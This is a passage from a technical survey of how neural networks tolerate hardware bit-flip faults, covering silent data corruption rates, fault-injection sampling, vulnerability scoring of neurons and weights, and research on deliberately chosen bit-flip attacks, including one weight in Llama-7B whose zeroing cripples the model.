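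|---|---|---|---|
| NiN, ImageNet | FP32 / FP16 | latches and on-chip memory | 1.62% / 0.28% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | FP32 / FP16 | latches and on-chip memory | 0.38% / 0.32% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | INT8 | neuron output | 0.8% |
| GoogleNet / ResNet50, ImageNet | INT8 | neuron output | 0.3% / 0.25% |
| ShuffleNet / SqueezeNet, ImageNet | INT8 | neuron output | 0.7% / 0.35% |
| VGG19, ImageNet | INT8 | neuron output | 0.15% |
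| VGG16, ImageNet | 32-bit fixed point | neuron output | 1.04% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) | 32-bit fixed point | neuron output | 0.32% |
| VGG11, traffic signs | 32-bit fixed point | neuron output | 0.1% |
| Two driving networks | 32-bit fixed point | neuron output | 0.12% / 0.092% |

A final entry, for a commercial driving model, says only "very low".

The experiments in the table differ too much to rank the networks. AlexNet on ImageNet appears with three different values, from 0.32% to 0.8%. VGG16 has a rate seven times that of VGG19, although the two networks have nearly the same design. The VGG16 figure comes from 32-bit fixed point, where the top bits can be worth far more than any normal activation, and the VGG19 figure comes from 8-bit integers, which leave much less room for a large error.

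The location of the fault also matters. A flip in a latch may affect only one of the hundreds of products a neuron sums, and ReLU may remove the error before the neuron produces its output. A flip in the output itself occurs after those steps, so they cannot mask it. A driving network that outputs a steering angle has no top class, so it needs a different definition of a wrong answer. A fair comparison of architectures requires the same number format, fault location and definition of a wrong answer.

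The table's range of about 0.09% to 1.6% excludes ConvNet, the least resilient of the four networks in 2017, and the wide fixed-point format in which AlexNet's rate was 7.19%, so 1.6% is not an upper limit. The studies still support the view that most single faults in most tested classifiers are harmless.

### Faults in stored weights

The experiments so far inject one transient fault per run, but Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Ares*, studied faults that stay in memory. They flipped each bit of the stored weights with the same probability, called the bit error rate, and measured accuracy as they raised this rate. They tested five image classifiers and a network that recognises spoken digits. To check the method, they lowered the supply voltage of the weight memory on a real chip until bits began to fail. The simulated classification error differed from the error measured on the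 chip by 12% on average.

In every network, accuracy barely changed at low error rates, then fell steeply past a threshold. With a 16-bit fixed-point format, the highest rate that caused no loss of accuracy ranged from 4 flips per billion bits in VGG16 to 6 per million in LeNetCNN, a small network for handwritten digits. Much of this 1,500-fold difference comes from network size. VGG16 has about 135 million weights, so its limit is roughly 9 flipped bits in the whole network. LeNetCNN has about 600,000 weights and a limit of roughly 58 flipped bits, about seven times as many.

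Reagen and colleagues also found that networks tolerate more faults when their number format covers a smaller range. LeNetFC, another digit recogniser, tolerated a fault rate ten times higher in an 8-bit format with two integer bits than in the 16-bit format with three. In VGG16 and ResNet50, activations tolerated up to 50 times as many errors per bit as weights did, which the researchers attribute to the reuse of weights in convolutional layers.

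Tolerance of bit errors varied by a factor of up to 2,781 between parts of the same network. The largest difference was in a classifier with 270,000 weights in its fully connected layers and 7.6 million in its convolutional layers. A larger layer receives more bit flips at the same error rate, but a 28-fold difference in size can explain only a small part of the difference in tolerance.

Hong and colleagues cite an image classifier that lost no more than 5% accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. They credit the result to Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017), in *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*. In the original experiment, however, the classifier had about 2.8 million 16-bit weights. On average, across many randomly damaged copies, it kept at least 95% of its original accuracy up to a bit error rate of 2 in 100,000, or about 890 flipped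 bits.

The network tolerated a rate of 1 in 1,000 only after Qin and colleagues added a safeguard. They used one bit of each weight as a check bit and set the weight to zero whenever the check revealed an error. The quoted figure of 2,600 out of 2.5 million is also about 1 in 1,000, so it may come from misreading this protected version's rate per bit as a rate per parameter. At 1 flip per 1,000 bits, the network would have about 45,000 flipped bits.

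Even the unprotected result depends on a favourable number format. Qin and colleagues avoided standard 16-bit floating point because they expected flips in the high exponent bits to ruin the network. Their format covers only the range between the smallest and largest trained weights, so no flip can take a weight outside it. Error tolerance also varied greatly with the task. In the same format, a digit recogniser tolerated a bit error rate of 1.2%, which damages more than one weight in six, while a larger network that tells cats from dogs tolerated a rate of only one in a million.

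### From SDC probability to failure rate

A chip with more unprotected bits suffers more faults, so it can be unsafe even if its SDC probability is low. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the raw fault rate, size and SDC probability of each component, add the results, and compare the total with the ISO 26262 limit of 10 FIT for the whole chip. According to their retrospective, this limit is for ASIL-D, the standard's strictest level.

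Their case study uses a version of the Eyeriss accelerator scaled to 16-nanometre technology, with 16-bit fixed point. The global buffer holds 784 kilobytes, or 6.125 megabits. At a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, it suffers faults at a rate of

20.49 × 6.125 = 125.5 FIT

With AlexNet, 0.16% of these faults change the answer, so the buffer contributes 0.20 FIT. With ConvNet, 69.7% do, and the same buffer contributes 87.5 FIT. The other components add the following:

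| Component | AlexNet: SDC probability | AlexNet: FIT | ConvNet: SDC probability | ConvNet: FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global buffer | 0.16% | 0.20 | 69.70% | 87.47 |
| Weight buffers | 3.17% | 3.00 | 66.37% | 62.74 |
| Image registers | 0.00% | 0.00 | 70.90% | 3.57 |
| Partial-sum registers | 0.06% | 0.006 | 27.98% | 2.82 |
| Arithmetic latches | – | 0.002 | – | 0.84 |
| Total | | 3.2 | | 157.4 |

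ConvNet's error rate of 157 FIT is almost sixteen times the limit of 10 FIT for the whole chip. At that rate, a million cars that each drive for an hour a day would together have a silent error about every six days. AlexNet's rate is below the limit, but it is still nearly a third of what the whole chip is allowed.

A component's share of failures depends as much on its size as on its SDC probability. ConvNet's image registers have the highest SDC probability in the table but account for only 2% of the network's failures, because they are small.

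These totals are estimates based on a raw fault rate that Li and colleagues extrapolated from measurements on 28-nanometre memory, after correcting what they believed was a mistake in the source. They list the weight buffer in each processing engine as 3.52 kilobytes, but their failure rates match a size of 3.52 kilobits. If kilobytes were correct, AlexNet's weight buffers alone would contribute 24 FIT. The calculation also treats all wrong answers alike, whether the network mistakes a truck for a bird or one breed of dog for another.

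### What an average can hide

Random injection estimates averages well. If the true SDC probability is 0.3%, 3,000 random injections will usually give an estimate within 0.2 percentage points of it, however many neurons the network has.

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same precision with fewer runs by using the fact that the same bit flip has different effects on different starting values. For each layer and bit position, it divides the normal values into intervals within which a flip causes a similar change, then makes more injections in the intervals where values often fall and the outcome is harder to predict. This reduced the number of injections by a factor of up to 72 compared with an earlier sampling method. It also gave more accurate estimates on ResNet8, a network small enough that every activation fault can be tested on 5,000 images.

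An average is only meaningful for the kinds of fault in the sample. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Thales* that common software tools treat every weight and activation as equally likely to be hit. On a real accelerator, the probabilities differ by orders of magnitude because some values stay in the circuits much longer than others. The tools also leave out the control circuits. For AlexNet, the usual method predicted a 0.7% loss of accuracy after a fault, while a method that accounted for the hardware predicted 11.4%.

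Most of this difference comes from crashes, which Tyagi and colleagues count as zero accuracy. When they left out faults in the global control circuits, their estimate was slightly more optimistic than the usual method's. In this test, the usual method therefore missed crashes but did not underestimate the harm from corrupted data.

Uniform sampling can also exaggerate the harm that faults cause. Tung and colleagues found that faults in GPU logic flipped exponent bits less often than mantissa bits. At least for faults of this type, an experiment that gives every bit the same chance of flipping will therefore include too many exponent flips, which are the most damaging.

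Even an accurate average can hide large differences between faults. Reagen and colleagues tested 100 random fault patterns on LeNetCNN at the same bit error rate. The average classification error was 12.2%, but the median was 6.8%, so a minority of the patterns did much more damage than the rest.

Rare critical neurons are even harder to find this way. VGG16 computes about 15 million activations for each image. If corrupting any of 100 particular activations always changed the answer, a campaign of 3,000 random injections would have only a 2% chance of hitting at least one of them. Together, those 100 would add less than 0.001 percentage points to the average SDC probability. Measuring every neuron with 1,000 injections each would take 15 billion runs. For the smaller network MobileNet, Tyagi and colleagues estimate that testing every possible fault site in software would take 111 years at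 one second per site.

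## How critical neurons are found and how concentrated the risk is

Researchers use "critical" in three ways. Some apply it to important neurons, which the network needs to produce correct answers. Others apply it to vulnerable neurons, where a fault is likely to change the output. Others apply it to a single fault, meaning one combination of site, bit and input that produces a wrong answer.

When the toy network classifies the picture of a truck, neuron A is the important one, but neuron B is more vulnerable to upward errors. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit of B's value changes it from 0 to 2, which changes the answer from truck to bird, so the flip is a critical fault for this picture. The same flip would be harmless if truck led bird by more than 1.4.

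Critical faults can be extremely rare but easy to cause at the right moment. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a search for them in a complete driving system. Trying all 41 fault types throughout a simulated drive would have taken 272 days, so the researchers used a probabilistic model of the system to pick moments when the car was still safe but a fault would make it unsafe. They searched three driving scenarios and found 561 critical faults, all in two of the scenarios. None of their random single injections caused a hazard. About a quarter of the critical faults corrupted the throttle value, and 15% corrupted the class of an obstacle.

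### Vulnerability and the concentration curve

A neuron contributes to the risk only if faults reach it and also change the output. Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues (2020), in *HarDNN*, therefore define vulnerability as a product:

vulnerability = chance of a hit × chance that a hit changes the output

If ECC protects the memory, most errors arise in the arithmetic. A part of the network that does 2% of the multiply-and-accumulate operations then has 2% of the errors. If 1% of those errors change the output, the part's vulnerability is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002. A part where 10% of errors change the output is ten times as sensitive, but if it does only 0.1% of the operations, its vulnerability is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or half as much.

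The network's total vulnerability is the sum of its neurons' vulnerabilities. Plotting the share of that total held by the top *k*% of neurons, ranked from most to least vulnerable, shows how concentrated the risk is. Suppose ten neurons are equally likely to be hit by a fault, and a hit changes the output 10% of the time for one neuron and 1% of the time for each of the other nine. The top 10% of neurons then hold 10/19, or 53%, of the total. If all ten were equally vulnerable, the top 10% would hold 10%.

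Noise can make this curve look steeper than it is. Suppose 1,000 neurons all have the same 0.5% risk, and an experimenter injects 100 faults into each. By chance, about 9% of the neurons will show two or more harmful faults, and these neurons will appear to hold 39% of the risk. One remedy is to rank the neurons with one set of injections and measure their share of the risk with another. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly ranked parts of the network on 80% of their images and checked the result on the other 20%.

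### Testing every fault

Exhaustive injection tries every fault on a list and records each outcome. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, did this for ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 268,346 weights of 32 bits. They tested each bit stuck at 0 and stuck at 1, which makes 17,174,144 faults, and ran all 10,000 test images for each one. This took about 37 days. For MobileNetV2, with 141 million faults, it took 54. (One of the two stuck values always matches the bit's correct value, so half of these faults can't change anything.)

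Testing every possible fault is impractical in larger networks. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues count 640 million single-bit experiments for the image classifier VGG19 and 2.4 billion for the convolutional layers in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. For the driver-assistance system OpenPilot, they give 186 million single-bit faults and 5.8 billion faults with two flips in the same weight. The 5.8 billion figure counts each pair of bits twice, so there are 2.9 billion distinct pairs, which is still far too many to test.

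Even exhaustive testing gives exact results only for the listed faults and the tested inputs. Nearly all the methods below were checked against single-bit flips, and Bires and colleagues say their study does not evaluate whether that fault model is realistic.

### How many random trials are enough

Statistical injection tests a random sample of the list. For *N* possible faults, the sample size that gives an error margin *e* is

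*n* = *N* / (1 + *e*² × (*N* − 1) / (*t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*)))

where *p* is the expected share of harmful faults and *t* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting *p* to 0.5 gives the largest and therefore safest sample. When *N* is very large, the formula reduces to *t*² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*², so a margin of one percentage point takes 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01², or about 9,600 trials, however big the network is.

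That sample estimates only the network-wide average and can miss rare critical sites, as the VGG16 example showed. Suppose one site in 10,000 is critical and a fault there always changes the output. The chance that 3,000 random trials miss every critical site is 0.9999^3000, or 74%. With 9,600 trials it is still 38%, and it takes about 30,000 trials to have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. In a network with ten million sites, a thousand would be critical, and 30,000 trials would find about three of them.

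Ruospo and colleagues used their exhaustive results to show that an average over the whole network does not show which layers are most at risk. At 99% confidence, the formula requires 16,625 injections for all of ResNet-20. If these are distributed in proportion to layer size, only 27 fall in the first layer, too few to distinguish a layer where 1% of faults are harmful from one where 5% are. The error margin averaged 1.57 percentage points across the layers of ResNet-20 and 3.28 across those of MobileNetV2, instead of the intended 1.

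To fix this, they apply the formula separately to each bit position in each layer. With *p* at 0.5 throughout, this takes 4.9 million injections in ResNet-20, or 28% of the full list. To reduce that number, they estimate *p* for each bit position from how far a flip there moves the weights on average. A flip in the lowest mantissa bit barely moves a weight, so *p* is close to zero and a few injections are enough. This version needed 207,837 injections, or 1.21% of the list, and its average margin for a layer was 0.08 points.

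The method can identify vulnerable layers and bit positions, but not individual vulnerable weights, because it averages the risk at each bit position across all the weights in a layer.

### Searching the bits of one value

If the effect of errors is monotonic, meaning that a larger error does at least as much harm as a smaller one, then each value has a boundary, and only bit flips above it change the output. BinFI, a fault injector built by Chen and colleagues (2019), finds this boundary by binary search, halving the remaining range with each test, so it doesn't have to test every bit.

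In an 8-bit value with bits numbered from 0 to 7, the search might begin by flipping bit 4. If that flip is harmless, bits 0 to 3 count as harmless too. If flipping bit 6 is then harmful, bit 7 counts as harmful, and one more test settles bit 5. This classifies all eight bits with three injections, and a 32-bit value takes about five. BinFI's developers reported that it found 99.56% of the critical bits in activations, and that 99.63% of the bits it flagged were critical.

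The rule can fail when flipping different bits moves the value in opposite directions. The integer 5 is 0101 in binary. Flipping the third bit from the right lowers it to 1, while flipping the second raises it to 7. If only upward errors are harmful, as in neuron B, the lower bit is critical and the higher one is not.

In *FKeras*, Weng, Meza and colleagues (2024) tested BinFI outside its original setting, on weights in short fixed-point formats. One of their networks compresses sensor data on a chip designed for the Large Hadron Collider, where radiation often flips bits. Flipping every weight bit in this network showed that 8,080 of the 12,720 were sensitive. BinFI missed 676 of these, or 8.4%, although the paper reports 5%. BinFI also had to flip about half of all the bits, because a binary search saves little when a weight has only six. It does not rank the weights, because it finds a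 boundary within each value without comparing one value with another.

Weng and colleagues also report that Ruospo and colleagues' method missed many sensitive bits, up to 76% in one network. This is a harsh test for a sampling method, which flips only some of the bits to estimate a rate and so cannot identify sensitive bits it never flipped.

### Scores that need no fault injection

Other methods calculate a score for each neuron or weight from fault-free runs. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation, is the basis of the sensitivity index described earlier. It starts at the output, where the correct class receives a relevance of 1, and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. A neuron's criticality score is its average relevance over many training images. Schorn and colleagues report that in one of their earlier studies,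 these scores predicted resilience better than gradients did.

For the truck picture in the toy network, A receives all the relevance and B receives none. Ranking A above B is wrong for errors that raise a neuron's value but right for faults that set it to zero, because zeroing A removes truck's lead and zeroing B changes nothing. Averaging over many pictures helps, since B would gain relevance from pictures of birds. Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues (2023) still object in *DeepVigor* that merging a neuron's scores across output classes loses information about the network as a whole.

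A gradient is the slope of an output or of the loss at the fault-free value. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a measure called gain, which uses the same two quantities as the margin condition described earlier. For each wrong class, it divides the squared sensitivity difference by the squared margin, and sums the results. Multiplying the gain by the variance of the error gives an upper limit on the chance that the error changes the answer. With a sensitivity difference of 0.03 and a margin of 1.5, the gain is 0.0004. Errors with a typical size of 10 have a variance of 100, so they change the answer at most 4% of the time. For errors the size of an exponent flip, the limit is far above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the probability.

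*Aspis* scores weights with a method from pruning, the practice of deleting weights a network can do without. The score uses a Taylor expansion to estimate how much each weight contributes to the network's accuracy. Schmedding and colleagues use this score to decide which weights to protect, so they treat a weight's importance as a stand-in for its vulnerability.

Weng and colleagues add curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. If a fault changes a weight by *d*, the loss changes by approximately

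slope × *d* + ½ × curvature × *d*²

Training drives the average slope towards zero, so a weight can have almost no slope and still be sensitive because the loss curves steeply around it. The Hessian is the table of all these curvatures, with one row and one column for each weight. It is too large to store for most networks, but a few of its eigenvectors, the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, capture most of the useful information. The score for all the weights θ is

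Σ λ_*i* × (*v_i* · θ) × *v_i*

where *v_i* is one of these directions and λ_*i* is the curvature along it. The time needed grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Weng and colleagues then rank the top bits of all the weights by score, followed by all the second bits, and so on.

### How well the scores predict vulnerability

Weng and colleagues had flipped every weight bit in four small networks, so they could compare predicted and actual rankings. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The first three networks are versions of the collider chip's network, and the fourth sorts small images into ten classes.

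| Network | Weight bits | All bits: bit position alone | All bits: Hessian | Top bits only: Hessian | Top bits only: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10,240 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 12,720 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Large | 61,344 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Image classifier | 459,520 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Across all bits, the Hessian adds very little to the rule that higher bits matter more. It mainly helps distinguish between weights at the same bit position, at least for the high bits. The correlation for the top bit of the medium network is 0.51 in the paper's text but 0.75 in its comparison chart. Both scores are nearly useless for the lowest bits of the collider networks, but flips in those bits do little harm.

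In the image classifier, even the Hessian's advantage at a single bit position mostly disappears. Ranking the top bits by the order in which the software stores the weights gave a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the Hessian. In the lowest bits, storage order did better, at 0.80 compared with 0.62. The software stores weights layer by layer, so a weight's layer probably accounts for much of its sensitivity.

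These conditions favour a score based on slopes and curvature. A six-bit weight in the medium network has one integer bit, so no flip can change it by more than 2. In floating point, an exponent flip can move a value so far that the slope and curvature at the original value no longer describe the flip's effect. Ahmadilivani and colleagues also judge the injection-free scores in *HarDNN* much less accurate than fault injection.

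The scores take less time to compute than fault injection, however. For ResNet50, Mahmoud and colleagues' injections took 35.5 hours, compared with 2.5 hours for gradients and about a minute for the average size of the activations. Gain took more than 15 hours because it needs a separate backward pass for nearly every class.

### Finding the values that do harm

A different approach is to find how far a neuron's output must move before the answer changes. *DeepVigor* does this for every neuron, in three steps:

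1. Add a large error, +10,000 or −10,000, to the neuron's output and compute the gradient. If the gradient is zero for at least 98% of the images, no further search is necessary. This step eliminated up to 48% of the neurons.
2. For the remaining neurons, search for the smallest upward and downward errors that change the top class, within 500,000 of the correct value.
3. Flip each bit of the neuron's output on paper, so to speak: calculate the new value and look up which range the error falls in, without running the network again.

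Suppose the search shows that raising a neuron's value by more than 40 changes the network's answer for one image, and raising it by more than 90 changes the answer for another. A rise of 30 is then safe for both images, and a rise of 100 is harmful for both. Ahmadilivani and colleagues call errors between 40 and 90 semi-vulnerable, since their effect depends on the image.

They checked the ranges by injecting random bit flips into six image classifiers. At least 99.9% of the faults predicted to be harmless left the answer unchanged, and at least 99.9% of those predicted to be harmful changed it. By definition, these figures exclude faults in the semi-vulnerable range, for which the method makes no definite prediction. The agreement suggests that errors beyond the threshold seldom become harmless again, although the example with two ReLU neurons showed that they can.

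On average, the search takes 9.1 runs of the network per neuron, compared with 32 for flipping every bit of a 32-bit activation. For 8-bit activations, flipping every bit would take only eight runs, so the saving would disappear. The ranges would still have the advantage of applying to any error in a single neuron, including several flipped bits at once.

### Meta's Parameter Vulnerability Factor

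Jiao, Lin and colleagues, in *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems*, describe the Parameter Vulnerability Factor (PVF), which Meta uses for stored parameters. The PVF is the probability that corrupting a particular parameter leads to an incorrect output. To measure it, the experimenter picks a target (one weight, a layer or a whole table), injects a random fault and runs the model on test data. After *N* repetitions with different faults and inputs, the experimenter calculates the PVF by dividing the number of correct outputs that became incorrect by *N*.

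Their open example is DLRM, a recommendation model that predicts what a user will click on. Its embedding tables store a list of numbers for each item or user, and its dense layers combine them. One random bit flip in the dense layers nearest the output gave a PVF of 0.4%. The PVF was much lower for the embedding tables because each prediction uses few of their entries. With 128 flips at once, the PVF rose to 40% in the dense layers near the output and 10% in those near the input.

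Jiao and colleagues write that at a PVF of 0.4%, four out of every 1,000 inferences will be incorrect. This is true only if every inference has a bit flip, because PVF, like an SDC probability, doesn't include the chance that a bit flip occurs.

They also measured three recommendation models that Meta uses in production. Flipping the highest exponent bits of the dense weights gave an average PVF above 20%, and for certain weights it was close to 100%. One weight can therefore be several times as vulnerable as another, even when the fault is in the same kind of bit.

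### How concentrated the risk is

Mahmoud and colleagues made the broadest measurement, covering eleven combinations of network and image dataset. They measured the vulnerability of each feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces as it moves across the picture. The most vulnerable 30% of feature maps accounted for 76% of the corrupted outputs on average. A map in that group was therefore about seven times as vulnerable, on average, as one outside it, but the remaining 70% of maps still accounted for almost a quarter of the corrupted outputs.

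Some of the difference may come from size, because a map that requires more operations is also hit by more faults. Comparing vulnerability with the number of operations instead of the number of maps removes this effect. In SqueezeNet, the maps responsible for 90% of the vulnerability performed less than 30% of the operations. Vulnerability was less concentrated in the other networks, but in all of them the riskiest maps accounted for a larger share of the vulnerability than of the operations. This makes duplicating only those maps worthwhile.

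Feature maps are also practical to test individually. AlexNet has only 1,152 of them, compared with 484,992 neurons, so Mahmoud and colleagues needed about 14 million runs to make 12,288 injections in each map. They saved more runs by measuring how much each fault changed the loss instead of only counting changed answers, because the loss also reflects faults that lower confidence in the right answer without changing it. In ResNet50, 256 injections per map gave almost the same ranking by this measure as 2,048 did.

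For weights, the results range from extreme concentration to none:

| Network | Share of weight bits that are sensitive |
|---|---|
| Collider network, large | 6.55% |
| Collider network, medium | 63.5% |
| Image classifier | 82.72% |
| Collider network, small | 100% |

Weng and colleagues count a bit as sensitive even if flipping it does little harm. In the collider networks, a bit is sensitive if flipping it raises the average error at all. In the image classifier, a bit is sensitive if flipping it causes even one of 8,313 images to be misclassified. Sensitive bits can therefore be common even when a small share of bits causes most of the harm. In the medium network, the top bits make up one-sixth of all the weight bits but caused 71% of the total increase in error.

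The large collider network has fewer sensitive bits than the small one even in absolute terms, about 4,000 compared with 10,240. Weng and colleagues conclude that larger and more accurate networks are less sensitive. But the three networks also differ in layout and number format, and the image classifier doesn't fit the pattern even though it is larger than all three.

Bit position accounts for much of the concentration in floating-point networks too. Ahmadilivani and colleagues found that the top exponent bit was usually the most vulnerable bit in a neuron. If flipping that bit always changed the answer and flipping any of the other 31 never did, the neuron's vulnerability to a random flip would be 1/32, or 3.1%. In a network of such neurons, the risk would be concentrated in 3.1% of the bits but spread evenly over all the neurons.

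Measurements therefore support the claim that a minority of components carries most of the risk for feature maps and bit positions, and for the weights of some small networks. For individual neurons in large networks, the claim is mostly an assumption. Ahmadilivani and colleagues come closest to testing it. They calculated a vulnerability factor for every neuron in their six networks, but they plot the neurons of only one layer, in the small classifier LeNet-5. Other papers often infer the claim from how important each part is to the network's normal operation. Weng and colleagues argue that because networks have more weights than they need, some weights must be more sensitive to faults than others. This redundancy explains why a network can lose many of its weights, but not how it responds when a fault makes one of the unneeded weights huge.

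### Whether the critical parts stay the same

A list of critical neurons is useful only if it still holds for inputs that the experimenter did not test. *DeepVigor* calculated its vulnerable ranges from training images, and they were about as accurate on test images. Mahmoud and colleagues' ranking of feature maps also carried over to images they had held back. In both cases the new images came from the same collection as the originals, so the results don't cover a change of camera or weather.

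The ranking of single neurons may change more between images than the ranking of feature maps. If a wheel moves from the left of the picture to the right, a different neuron in the same map responds to it. Mahmoud and colleagues give this as their reason for ranking maps, but they do not measure how much the ranking of neurons changes.

They tested whether the ranking depends on the type of error by replacing an activation with a random floating-point value, replacing it with a random 8-bit integer, or flipping one bit of an 8-bit integer. Single-bit flips changed the answer less often than the random values did, but each feature map's share of the total hardly varied. However, none of these errors could be very large, because the random floating-point values stayed within the largest magnitude seen in that map and 8-bit integers have a similar limit. The result therefore doesn't show that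 the ranking would hold for exponent flips, which can push almost any neuron far outside its normal range.

Mahmoud, Ruospo and Weng, with their colleagues, each tested one set of trained weights per network and dataset, so they could not check whether the same neurons stay critical when a network is retrained. There is reason to expect little overlap, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Neuron 17 in one training therefore has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the next. A list of critical neurons or feature maps would have to be redone after each retraining, while a finding about a bit position or a type of layer is more likely to still hold.

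## Faults chosen for maximum damage

A few deliberately chosen bit flips can do far more damage to a network than many random ones. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) flipped 100 random bits among the 93 million that store the weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and its accuracy fell by less than 1%. When they searched for damaging bits instead, 13 flips lowered the accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

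Random injection estimates the average accuracy over all fault sites, while a search looks for the minimum. Suppose a network has 70% accuracy and a million fault sites, and a fault at one of them reduces accuracy to zero while faults at the others have no effect. The average is then 69.99993% and the minimum is 0%.

A search can show that a disastrous set of faults exists, but not how many such sets there are. There are about 10^94 ways to choose 13 bits from 93 million, so random faults would practically never produce the set that Rakin and colleagues found. Most of these searches come from security research, because an attacker can choose which bits to flip. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) treats random errors, such as those in memory running at low voltage, separately from errors that an attacker selects.

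### How many parameters have a harmful bit

Hong and colleagues made the first systematic count of vulnerable parameters (weights and a few other learned numbers). They studied 19 image classifiers that store their parameters in 32-bit floating point, and called a parameter vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. For a network with 80% accuracy, that means falling below 72%.

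The researchers flipped every bit of every parameter in eight small networks that recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). Testing VGG16 this way would have taken 942 days, so they tested fewer bits in the larger networks. They flipped only the exponent bits in six networks for CIFAR10, a set of small colour pictures, and only the highest exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 parameters from five ImageNet networks. The table gives eight of the 19 results.

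| Network | Dataset | Parameters | Bits tested | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit recogniser | MNIST | 21,840 | all | 50.2% |
| Same network with PReLU | MNIST | 21,843 | all | 99.2% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 61,706 | all | 46.8% |
| AlexNet | CIFAR10 | 2.5 million | exponent | 47.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 | 14.7 million | exponent | 46.2% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 138 million | top exponent | 42.1% |
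| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 25.6 million | top exponent | 47.8% |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 27.2 million | top exponent | 40.8% |

All 19 networks except the PReLU network fell between 40% and 51%. Many of the flips did far more damage than the 10% threshold for counting a parameter as vulnerable. When Hong and colleagues raised the threshold to 80%, almost as many parameters still counted as vulnerable in the ImageNet networks ResNet50, InceptionV3 and DenseNet161.

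According to the paper's abstract, most of the 19 networks had a parameter that could cause a drop in accuracy of over 90%, but according to the introduction, all of them did. The abstract is more plausible because CIFAR10 has ten equally common classes, so a network that gives the same answer for every picture still gets 10% right. For the six CIFAR10 networks, falling to that level is a drop of at most 89%, so a drop of over 90% would require a network to do worse than guessing.

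### What predicts the harm

The position of the flipped bit and the direction of the flip mattered most. The harmful flips were mainly in the highest exponent bit. In the five networks where Hong and colleagues compared directions, every harmful flip went from 0 to 1. They found that nearly half the parameters in the CIFAR10 version of AlexNet were vulnerable. Almost every vulnerable parameter had exactly one harmful bit, with 1,185,964 harmful flips across 1,185,957 parameters.

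With ReLU, most of the vulnerable parameters were positive, because a huge negative weight usually produces a huge negative sum, which ReLU turns into zero. PReLU lets negative values through, so replacing ReLU with it made the negative parameters vulnerable too. This probably explains why the share is near one half in the ReLU networks and near 100% in the PReLU one. In the first and last layers, negative parameters were vulnerable even with ReLU.

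The network's design otherwise made little difference. Doubling the layers' width left the vulnerable share almost unchanged. Dropout, a training method that randomly switches neurons off, lowered it by at most 6.3 percentage points, with or without batch normalisation. InceptionV3's share is low largely because it includes parts that the network uses only in training. Excluding them raises the share to 46.5%.

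Hong and colleagues also retrained VGG16 to recognize traffic signs and ResNet50 to recognize flowers, keeping the early layers fixed. All the vulnerable parameters in the fixed layers stayed vulnerable, as did more than half of those in the retrained layers.

### Why random corruption can look mild

A random flip in a parameter with one harmful bit is usually harmless, because it will probably hit one of the other 31 bits. For VGG16 on ImageNet, Hong and colleagues divide 42.1%, the share of parameters with a harmful bit, by 32 and estimate that 1.32% of random flips do serious damage. This is a lower limit because it counts only the highest exponent bit. At that rate, 100 random flips would have a 74% chance of including at least one harmful flip.

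That doesn't fully explain the mild losses in other experiments. Hong and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Qin, Sun and Vucinic, in which a classifier lost at most 5% of its accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. At the rate Hong and colleagues found for their own AlexNet, which is about the same size, around 38 of 2,600 random flips would have been harmful. Even if only about 890 bits flipped, the lower count from the original experiment, around 13 would have been harmful. The losses were probably smaller because the 2017 number format kept every corrupted weight within the trained range. Hong and colleagues found the same effect when they stored LeNet-5 in 8-bit integers, which reduced the share of vulnerable parameters from 49% to zero.

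Integer formats protect much less against several chosen flips. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so the 93 million bits in Rakin and colleagues' experiment correspond to 8 bits per weight. *DeepNcode* (2024) analysed 7,500 simulated attacks on networks with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. Each attack changed about 40 weights on average. The attacks flipped the most significant bit in 71.4% of the changed 4-bit weights and 80.4% of the changed 8-bit ones, compared with the 25% and 12.5% expected if the bits had been random.

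In the usual signed-integer format, flipping a weight's most significant bit changes the weight by half its range (*SANAI*, 2026). The choice of weight also matters. *SANAI* scored every weight of a ResNet-18 by the damage an attack on it was likely to do, and the top 1% of weights accounted for most of the estimated damage. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), a study of 48 ImageNet networks, flipping the signs of random parameters typically had a negligible effect, but flipping those of carefully chosen parameters did not.

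### Single weights that a language model depends on

A single weight can be indispensable to a language model that has billions of them. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of Llama-7B's seven billion weights to zero. They measured the damage partly by perplexity, which expresses how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

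| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
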